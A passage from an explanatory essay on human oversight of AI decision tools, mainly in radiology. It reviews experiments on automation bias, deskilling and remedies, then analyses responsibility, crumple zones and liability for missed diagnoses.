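where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a normal, bell-shaped curve. A separate measure, the criterion, describes how suspicious she must be before she objects. A stricter criterion lowers both rates. Greater ability raises the hit rate without adding false alarms.

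Suppose a radiologist catches 85% of the diseased scans that a tool missed and wrongly recalls 1% of the healthy patients it did not flag, or about 94 a year. Her *d*′ is about 3.4. A year later she catches 40%. If she has only become more reluctant to disagree with the tool, her wrong recalls should have fallen to one or two a year. If they are still at about 94, her *d*′ has dropped to about 2.1, which means she has become worse at telling diseased scans from healthy ones, perhaps because she looks at them for less time. The exact figures assume a normal curve, but the comparison is useful without that assumption.

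Reluctance to override a tool and failure to notice its errors need different remedies. A manager can reduce reluctance by changing how she treats people who disagree with the tool, but that won't help a radiologist who no longer searches the image. A hospital that records only missed disease can't tell which problem it has. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists detecting wrong outputs and overriding them as separate measures of effectiveness.

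### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment mentioned at the beginning, which involved 27 radiologists. Of the 50 categories the tool suggested, the first ten were all correct and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
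| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an AI product. The radiologists also did no readings without suggestions, a limitation that Diagnostic Imaging reports. The gap between the columns therefore combines the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and the size of each is unknown.

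A British experiment did include unaided reading. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced readers from the national breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. The 39% is a direct measurement of *b*, and is just below the 40% for the less careful readings in the scan example.

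The same readers did not always follow the tool, however. On 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, the share that they correctly cleared rose from 21% without it to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such case, in which six of ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area when reading alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool's marks had low suspicion scores, which may have reassured the readers.

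Readers thus recalled fewer patients in both groups, as they would if the tool had made their criterion stricter. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the missed cancers, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That could mean a less thorough search, but the change is small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity. Every reader worked without the tool first, so differences between the two sessions could have contributed to the result.

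A study of knee scans came to a much more favourable overall result. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn ligament in 200 cases, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the tool. The researchers could compare each clinician's two answers on each scan:

- In 833 of the 8,000 assisted readings, correct advice replaced a clinician's wrong answer with the right one.
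- In 132, wrong advice replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

These 132 readings made up 45.5% of the mistakes that clinicians made with the tool. The percentage is high partly because the tool had removed so many other mistakes. How often clinicians switched answers is a better measure of their resistance to bad advice. Clinicians who had been right on their own switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time when the tool was wrong, while those who had been wrong switched to the right answer about 97% of the time when the tool was right.

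The clinicians were also unaware of the problem. Before the test, the researchers had explained the tool's accuracy, shown examples of its mistakes and warned against relying on it when its stated confidence was low. All 20 clinicians they later interviewed denied that the tool had misled them.

Written advice from a chatbot can mislead doctors too. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors came from several institutions in Pakistan, and all had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the original recommendations, and half received recommendations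 with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Doctors who got the original advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those who got the faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If all of the loss came from the three faulty cases, it was about 28 points on each. About 70% of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, so some avoided the errors by not consulting it. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show that faulty advice was worse than none. It also can't show that the training was useless, because every doctor had received it.

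### Why people defer or stop looking

The rarity of the tool's misses may be the hardest cause to remove. At the hospital in the scan example, a radiologist who catches 40% of these misses finds only four cases in a year of reading unflagged scans. All her other searches, including those where she overlooks disease, seem to confirm that the tool was right. The visual-search researcher Jeremy Wolfe, quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), says readers are more likely to miss disease as it becomes rarer. Using software to remove the easy half of screening cases would not solve this, because it would only raise the share with disease from about 0.4% to 0.8%.

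She learns the opposite lesson from flags. Because 85% of them are false, when she investigates one, she usually finds that the patient is healthy. The same accurate tool can therefore make her too trusting when it flags nothing and too dismissive when it flags a patient, which lowers both *b* and *a* in the inequality.

The tool also changes where people look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without AI support, and were more accurate with it. They also spent more time on the suspicious areas that the software had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This helps when the mark is in the right place, but a tumour elsewhere gets less attention than it would without the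 tool.

Workload and the difficulty of checking reinforce each other. Reviews cited by van Zyl find automation bias more common under time pressure, and the insurance doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim had no time to check anything. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more when advice is harder to verify. A radiologist can recheck a marked patch in seconds, but a caseworker may need an hour to check a summary against a 300-page file, and without that hour she can only accept the summary or disregard it.

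The evidence is mixed for another assumption in many accounts of automation bias, that machines have a special authority. Dratsch and colleagues built up trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, and the readers then followed many wrong ones. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, and did not find that they followed the algorithm more. Some of what looks like deference to software may be ordinary deference to confident advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that the fluent language of chatbots strengthens this deference, but notes that the studies it reviewed did not test the idea directly.

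Fear of blame for a mistaken override affects some decisions more than others. If a radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient undergoes an unnecessary test and few people will criticise her. Fear therefore encourages her to keep flags, which keeps *a* from falling but leaves more false alarms. It gives her less reason to search unflagged scans, because she does not visibly disagree with the tool when she accepts that a scan is healthy.

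### People and tools compared with either alone

A professional who improves with a tool's help may still do worse than the tool alone. Researchers therefore often compare the combination with whichever of the two performs better alone. If the combination beats both, they call the result complementarity or synergy.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average loss, as reported in an earlier version of the paper, was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations did better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people.

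The override inequality suggests a reason. A person who is better than the tool at a task can usually tell when its advice is bad. If the tool is better, she is wrong in most of their disagreements and gains only by recognising the exceptions. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* makes the related point that people can improve on their own results by always following a more accurate tool. In that case, accuracy is no reason to involve a person, though there may be legal or ethical reasons to.

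Doctors may also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some doctors access to a language model in addition to their usual resources. There were 50 doctors, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have rejected good answers, but others may never have received them because they asked poor questions, so the result does not isolate aversion to the model's advice.

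A more recent synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), uses AI agents to search for new experiments, extract their results and update the analysis with little human involvement. It estimates that people and AI working together perform 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). The interval overlaps with the earlier one, so the higher figure isn't good evidence that collaboration has got worse. The limited human checking is also a reason to doubt the estimate.

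An average loss doesn't rule out gains on a particular task. In the knee-scan study, the tool alone was right in about 91% of cases and the clinicians alone in 87%, but together they were right in 96%. The clinicians had the patient's medical history and examination results as well as the scan, which may have helped them recognise some of the tool's mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* gives another reason to be cautious about the average. It reanalysed the 74 studies behind the earlier meta-analysis and found that most never told participants whether their decisions had been right. Those participants had little chance to learn when to trust the tool, while a radiologist who hears about later diagnoses could learn this over years.

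### Discrimination and overrides

Discrimination is difficult for an overseer to detect because one decision seldom reveals it. A recommendation to interview Marco instead of Maria may be correct. The problem appears only when someone compares hundreds of recommendations and finds that the tool recommends women less often than equally qualified men.

The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this with the 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals mentioned earlier, who worked in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul and colleagues gave some of them recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. When they chose without AI, gender and nationality had less influence, but their own biases still affected their choices. In interviews, participants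 said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation.

These results don't show that the professionals approved of the discrimination. Someone who sees only a few pairs of candidates may be unable to detect it. Her *d*′ for unfair recommendations would then be close to zero, however willing she is to object, and training her to be more suspicious would produce more overrides but not fairer ones. The remedy is to compare outcomes across many cases, as Baum and Laux recommend for patterns of error in general.

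Selective adherence could add to the unfairness. In a second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They did not find this pattern in a third experiment, which they ran with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, though it may fade as people forget the scandal.

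Professionals have done better in at least one real office. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a period when a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

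The workers didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not take into account. They therefore had independent evidence against the score.

Overrides in the county also reduced racial disparities. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to 9%. This doesn't prove that their decisions were better, because the county can't observe what would have happened to every child if it had decided otherwise. But it is evidence that professionals don't always follow a score.

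### Loss of skill

If radiologists get worse at reading scans without help, *b* will fall even if they search every unflagged image carefully. The most discussed evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and software can mark possible adenomas, growths that may become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma in about 28% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22% after.

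Van Zyl considers this the clearest real-world evidence that continuous AI support can reduce unaided performance, and describes the fall as 6%. But it was 6 percentage points, so doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. That would be a serious loss for patients whose doctor's software is switched off.

The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards. Tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. The patients examined without AI in the later period may also have differed from the earlier ones.

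Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have got used to waiting for the software's mark and searched less actively when it was absent, while still being able to recognise adenomas. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A hospital could test this by having doctors work without the tool on randomly chosen days and checking whether detection recovers after a few weeks of practice.

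The risk may be greater for people who are still learning the skill. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* notes that junior readers gained most from correct advice in one study and were most susceptible to wrong advice in another. A trainee who always sees the software's answer first may never learn to judge when it is wrong.

### Remedies

Interface designers can have a professional make her own judgment before she sees the tool's advice, or show her an explanation of the advice, with the mixed results described earlier. Other remedies change the advice itself or what she learns about its reliability.

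One option is to withhold advice that is likely to mislead. The knee-scan study found a range of scores in which the tool misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. It estimated that hiding the AI diagnosis for the 16 scans in that range would have cut misleading events by 41.7% and correcting events by only 3.2%. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265 out of 8,000 readings, a much smaller gain than the 41.7% figure suggests. The researchers based these estimates on answers they had already collected and did not repeat the test with the advice hidden.

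Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, examined a related strategy of withholding poor predictions when a tool is less accurate for certain groups of patients. They found that this can improve the joint performance of people and AI. At the hospital in the scan example, the screen would have to show a withheld output differently from "no flag", or radiologists could take the missing advice as reassurance. Like the abstaining tool described earlier, the strategy would also fail on scans where the software is confident but wrong.

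Warnings about reliability improved doctors' diagnostic scores in a randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was wrong in three of them. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on medical benchmarks. For each recommendation, this group saw a rating supplied by three other language models and a red, orange or green signal. Doctors in this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

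The doctors received two aids at once, so the trial can't show which one helped. The coloured signals reminded people to think and also gave them a second opinion from other models. The signals would be less useful if all the models made the same mistake, and a false green signal could make a wrong recommendation more convincing. In the knee-scan study, clinicians also saw a colour and a confidence figure, but still made more mistakes when the tool's confidence was low.

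Feedback on outcomes is promising, but the evidence for it is less direct. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found that joint performance was somewhat better in studies that told participants the right answers. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when participants also received feedback, and with worse performance when they did not. These comparisons are between different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. The practice cases that Dennstädt and colleagues recommend would be one way to give radiologists such feedback quickly.

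Dratsch has suggested further remedies, as reported by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), including displaying probabilities, teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. Accountability could encourage a radiologist to search harder, but it could also make her less willing to override the software if she expects more blame for disagreeing with it than for following it.

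### From the laboratory to the reading room

Like the provider's tests described earlier, these experiments used unrealistic sets of cases to get enough failures to study. Taib and colleagues chose 60 mammograms, 40 of them with cancer, and the tool had missed 14 of those 40. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong.

It is hard to know in which direction this distorts the results. Readers who notice frequent mistakes may become suspicious and resist wrong advice better in an experiment than at work. But they may also be less careful, because no patient suffers if they are wrong. A session of a few hours can't reproduce the trust or distrust that develops over months of using the same tool. According to AuntMinnie, the Nottingham-led team behind the eye-tracking study wanted its findings interpreted with such limits in mind and used to design further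 research. Two accompanying editorials called for research into the causes of the bias and for studies in a range of real clinics.

An AI tool can be beneficial overall even when automation bias is large. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane contrasts the eye-tracking study with one published in the same journal a week later, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of breast specialists. He attributes the difference to who was using the software. The results may also differ because the fall from 71% to 39% covers only cancers that the tool missed.

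The scan example shows how both results could be true. Suppose the hospital's radiologists find 85 of the 100 diseased scans without the tool, including seven of the ten that it misses. With the tool, they accept 98% of its correct flags but find only four of the ten it misses. They now find about 92 diseased scans a year, seven more than before. But they also miss the disease in about three patients a year whom they would have diagnosed without the tool. The patient whose disease went unreported may be one of those three, and she does not benefit from the increase in the annual total.

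## Responsibility, accountability and blame

When that patient asks who was responsible, she may want to know what caused the late diagnosis, who deserves blame for it, who owes her an explanation or who will pay. These questions can have different answers, but people often assume that an argument that settles one also settles the rest.

### Four senses of responsibility

Someone is causally responsible for a harm if it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. By this test, the late diagnosis may have many causes. The radiologist reported the scan as healthy. The software company chose a cut-off, and a lower one might have flagged the scan. The hospital decided how long each reading could take. Even a colleague who swapped shifts with the radiologist that day is a cause if he would have seen the disease, though nobody would blame him.

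Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise, and it requires some knowledge and control as well as a causal link to the outcome. If a radiologist misses disease that was too faint for any careful reader to see, her report still delays the diagnosis, but she doesn't deserve blame.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A radiologist who did nothing wrong still has this duty, because the patient and the hospital can't know that until she explains what she did. The manager who cut her reading time may deserve more blame but never have to explain the cut to anyone outside the finance department.

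Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, and the party that pays is often not the person who made the mistake. An NHS hospital normally pays for the negligence of a radiologist it employs. Someone can also deserve blame without being liable. A radiologist who signs a report without opening the scan has done something wrong, but if the patient happens to be healthy, there is no harm to compensate.

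### The argument from the signature

The simplest answer to the patient is that the person who signed the report is responsible for it. The RICS rules take a similar approach when they require a named surveyor to accept responsibility for using a tool's output. The argument has three premises:

1. The signer had the final say.
2. Whoever has the final say controls the outcome.
3. Whoever controls the outcome answers for it.

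The signer therefore answers for the outcome. But suppose the hospital has adopted the plan that allows 90 seconds per scan, and the software shows only "flag" or "no flag", without a score or a reason.

The first premise is true of the report. Only the radiologist could send it out, and she could write whatever she thought was right. She could even have spent six minutes on this scan. But nothing distinguished it from the other 180 or so unflagged scans that week, and giving each of them six minutes would have taken 18 hours instead of four and a half. Although she had the final say on any one scan, the hospital decided how much attention the scans got as a group.

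The second premise is false. A person in front of a locked safe is free to dial any combination, but she doesn't control whether it opens unless she knows the right one. Likewise, the radiologist was free to report disease, but she had little chance of finding out that this scan showed it. Suppose the tool misses ten diseased scans a year, and she would find seven of them with six minutes for each scan but only four with 90 seconds. She signs every report in both cases, but the hospital's staffing plan determines whether the other three patients are diagnosed. The company has some control too, because if it had displayed scores just below the cut-off, she would have known which scans to spend extra time on.

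The third premise is plausible, but it allows for more than one party to control an outcome, and "answers for it" could mean explaining the outcome, taking blame for it or paying for it. Partial control is enough to require the radiologist to explain her reading, but it justifies only partial blame. Whether she or anyone else must pay is a separate legal question. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that arrangements of this kind often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that the law should recognise this instead of making that person a scapegoat.

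A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. A professional who knows that 90 seconds is too short can object, refuse to sign or state in her reports that the reading was limited. If she signs for months without saying anything, she may deserve blame for signing off on a check she knew she wasn't carrying out. The same applies to the Cigna doctors if they signed denials in batches, as one of them described. But signing under such conditions is a different fault from overlooking a tumour, and a less serious one if objecting would have led to dismissal.

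### Responsibility gaps

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do. We normally blame a machine's maker or operator because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns from data follows rules that no person wrote and that may change as it is used. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do, neither has the control that fair blame requires.

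One reply is that a company can foresee an error rate without foreseeing each error. The provider of the scan tool can't say which patients its software will miss, but it knows from testing that the software misses about one diseased scan in ten. It decided to sell the product with that error rate and decided what to tell hospitals about it. Tschider argues more broadly in *Humans Outside the Loop* that people control every step in creating an AI product, from selecting the data to testing and tuning. The gap also narrows if the provider locks the software's rules before sale, so that it doesn't keep learning in the hospital.

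Other philosophers question the idea of a gap more directly. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argued that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Peter Königs (2022) asked why a gap would matter if there were one. If the patient receives an explanation, proper treatment and compensation, and the hospital changes its procedures, it isn't obvious that she loses anything more when no individual deserves blame. But she might reasonably think she does if she believes she is also owed an apology from someone at fault.

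Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the problem of responsibility into several gaps, including gaps in culpability and public accountability. This division seems the most useful reply, because an institution can close one gap and leave another open. For example, a compensation fund would pay a patient harmed by an error without anyone having to explain it.

Matthias's argument therefore applies poorly to the scan tool, whose failures are predictable on average. The more realistic worry is that the radiologist, the hospital and the company each had some control, and each can truthfully say that the others had more.

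### Crumple zones and liability sinks

When control is spread out like this, one person may still get the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, much of the public blame fell on operators who had been struggling with confusing automated systems.

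JOLT Digest, an online publication of Harvard's law and technology journal, applies the idea of a crumple zone to the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The automated system had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver. The case shows that an operator can face harsher consequences than the company whose system failed. It doesn't show that the driver was innocent, since she had been watching television. Calling someone a crumple zone implies that they received more than their share of the blame, so one first has to work out what that share was.

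Doctors' organisations make a similar claim about money. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) warns that clinicians could become "liability sinks", the obvious targets for a claim even when a defective tool contributed to the harm. It argues that they risk an allegation of negligence whether they reject a tool's good advice or follow its bad advice. In one of its two invented cases, which closely resembles the scan example, software finds nothing abnormal on a 64-year-old man's chest X-ray, and a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality. Six months later the man has lung cancer that has spread to his bones. A second look at the first X-ray reveals an abnormality that should have led to further tests.

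Medical Protection is a membership organisation that supports doctors and dentists facing negligence claims, so it has a direct interest in moving liability to software companies. RACP, the college that represents physicians in Australia and New Zealand, has a similar interest and gives a similar warning in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026). These interests don't make the argument wrong, but Medical Protection relies on hypothetical cases and acknowledges that it may take years to learn how many real claims arise. Even in its X-ray case, it says the radiologist and the developer should both be liable, which seems right because the abnormality was visible.

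Liability may also fall on the hospital more often than on the doctor. In the press release for the paper, *“Widening gulf” between AI and the law* (2026), Medical Protection says that patients who can't easily sue a developer may sue the users of its tool instead. The taxpayer would then pay for claims over NHS care, while private clinicians would depend on their insurance or indemnity. An NHS radiologist might therefore pay nothing but still go through an investigation that damages her reputation. Moving liability to the developer would spare the NHS some of the cost but do less to protect her from such an investigation.

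In *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, a law firm's response to the paper, Phillips (2026) points out that patients cannot choose whether a doctor uses AI. She also argues that negligence law can already divide blame, for example between a hospital that deployed a tool irresponsibly and a manufacturer that exaggerated its effectiveness. However, she is concerned that courts have decided too few cases about medical AI for anyone to predict how they would divide blame.

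Organisations can also create a crumple zone by the way they describe a tool. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to the environmental claims companies use to look greener than they are. The phrase suggests safety without describing what the person can see, when she can step in or whether stepping in makes any difference. The paper also criticises the word "loop". In engineering, a control loop sends the results of an action back to the controller, but a decision system rarely returns results to the people who contributed to it. A radiologist who never hears about later diagnoses, for example, isn't in a loop in this sense.

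Wilson and colleagues also quote Green's complaint that oversight policies let agencies avoid accountability for the harm their algorithms do. After an accident, it is convenient to blame the person whose presence had reassured customers. *Humanwashing* is a short conceptual paper and doesn't measure how common the practice is. But its test is easy to apply, because it requires anyone who advertises a human in the loop to give evidence of what that human changes. The hospital in the scan example could report how many of the tool's misses its radiologists catch.

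### Reasons to keep professionals responsible

Even so, one reason to keep professionals responsible for their decisions is that it keeps them careful. A radiologist who expects to answer for each report has a reason to look at the image herself, and to complain if the hospital doesn't give her time. If the software company took all the blame, her safest course would be to agree with the software.

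Fear of blame improves care only if the professional can take more care. A professional who has 90 seconds per scan can protect herself most easily by recalling more patients, but most of the extra patients would undergo unnecessary tests. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively under legal pressure. The survey covered one country and wasn't about AI, but it supports the view that liability can distort decisions before anyone sues.

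Professional responsibility also gives the affected person someone to question. The patient can find out who signed her report and ask that doctor what happened, whereas she may not know which company chose the cut-off score. This is a strong reason to make the radiologist accountable, but the hospital can still cover the cost while the radiologist explains the reading.

Finally, any rule that names one responsible party in advance spares the patient a dispute in which the radiologist may blame the hospital's schedule, the hospital may blame the software, and the software company may reply that the hospital misused it. Making the signer responsible would achieve this, but the hospital is usually a better choice than the radiologist because it can pay, controls the schedule, and chose the software.

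The limits of the signer rule are clearer in hiring. In *AI liability in Europe*, Botero Arcila asks who should compensate an applicant if a tool discriminates under the supervision of a human resources professional: the developer, the company that bought the tool or the professional's employer. Because discrimination rarely shows in a single decision, the employer is better placed than the recruiter to detect it. Holding the recruiter responsible would give the applicant a specific person to blame but would do little to stop the tool from discriminating.

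### How potential jurors assign blame

In the US, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so researchers have studied how ordinary people judge doctors who use AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a representative sample of 2,000 US adults, recruited in March 2020. Each person read one of four versions of a story in which a doctor treats a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a dose five times as high, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

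In 2023, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table shows the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
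| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, Americans rated a dose 1.22 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose it was. By 2023, this difference had fallen to 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI advice, but the two surveys recruited participants through different companies and excluded different shares of them, so the fall may have other causes. Among German adults, the AI's agreement raised the rating of the standard dose by 0.30 points and barely raised that of the higher dose.

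German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient than the public, but they too rated a doctor who accepted standard advice as more reasonable (6.03) than one who rejected it (5.31). In all the stories where a doctor rejected the AI's advice, the advice turned out to be right. Hindsight may therefore explain some of the lower ratings for rejecting advice, and doctors who reject bad advice might be rated as more reasonable.

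Other experiments asked for a verdict instead of a rating. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, who read about radiologists sued for missing an abnormality. In one case, the radiologist had overlooked bleeding in the brain:

- When the story didn't mention AI, just over 56% sided with the patient.
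- When the AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did.
- When the AI had found it, nearly three quarters did.
- When the AI had missed it and participants learned how often the scans it clears are in fact abnormal, only a third did.

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, so there is little sign that an AI flagging nothing protects a radiologist by itself. Telling people the error rate made a much bigger difference. In the scan example, that rate is about 1 in 940, and a juror who heard it might well conclude that the radiologist had good reason to trust the tool. But the same figure could hide that the hospital gave her too little time to find the exceptions.

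*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a related experiment that varied the radiologist's procedure. In it, 282 people read about a radiologist who disagreed with an AI that had correctly flagged bleeding. When she had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when she had read it first without the AI and then again with it. Participants apparently gave her credit for forming her own opinion, which gives hospitals a legal as well as a medical reason to have radiologists read scans before seeing the AI's result. According to AJMC (2026), it is unknown whether a double reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality, as it did in the scan example.

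These experiments are better evidence of whom the public is inclined to blame than of who would win in court. Participants read short summaries and answered alone, without hearing opposing experts or deliberating as a jury. Many real claims settle before trial, and in England a judge normally decides a clinical negligence claim without a jury.

### What staff in one NHS trust said

British clinicians seem to accept much of this responsibility but doubt that they should carry it alone. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 28 clinicians, six AI developers and six administrators at one NHS trust in the West Midlands for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. Of all 40 interviewees, 28 thought that clinicians should bear primary responsibility for patients' outcomes, and 23 thought that developers or the institution should share accountability.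 At least 11 people must have held both views, which are compatible because the party with the largest share of responsibility need not have all of it.

A doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame the developers would bear if the AI's advice was wrong. Another expected patients to "blame me, not the system" if a tool for chest X-rays led to an unnecessary invasive test. One developer wanted an agreed procedure for deciding whether the user or the algorithm was at fault when a patient was wrongly prioritised. An administrator said that the organisation logged every recommendation and whether staff had followed it, but clinicians worried that such logs were not part of the trust's procedure for investigating serious incidents. If so, investigators might see the doctor's signature but not the software's recommendation.

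The study can't show what clinicians across the UK think. The researchers invited 58 people, but 18 didn't take part, and junior staff may have held back in focus groups that included senior colleagues. The study also left out patients, who might divide the responsibility differently.

### Fault according to control

A recent legal proposal tries to assign fault to whoever had control. Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta's *When Humans Retain the Signature but Lose Control* compares the law of Spain and France. As Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026) reports, she argues that a person's fault should depend on whether she had a "material capacity to control" the process and whether she used it. This capacity has four conditions:

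- access to relevant information;
- functional understanding of the tool;
- a real possibility of contradicting it;
- effective power to intervene.

The list overlaps with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, but it omits the overseer's intentions. Leaving them out makes sense for a test of fault, because a radiologist who could have caught the error is more at fault if they didn't care.

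The radiologist with 90 seconds has the power to intervene, since she writes the report. She may also understand the tool well. But she doesn't see its score, and she has too little time to find a reason to contradict the tool. On this test, she is probably not at fault for missing the disease. If she had been given six minutes and had spent them on her phone, she would have had the capacity and failed to use it. The test would need to treat avoidable ignorance the same way, or a radiologist who skipped the training could escape blame because she didn't understand the software.

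Silva Urdaneta argues that liability doesn't pass automatically to the hospital or the company when the professional lacks control. A court would have to identify who controlled the relevant technical, organisational and decision-making conditions. Madeira and colleagues similarly propose dividing accountability among developers, deployers and clinicians according to their control and their ability to prevent the harm. They expect that several parties will often be at fault. In the scan example, the 90-second limit is a reason to assign responsibility to the hospital. Asking who had control changes little for a surveyor in sole practice, because she set her own schedule and chose her own software.

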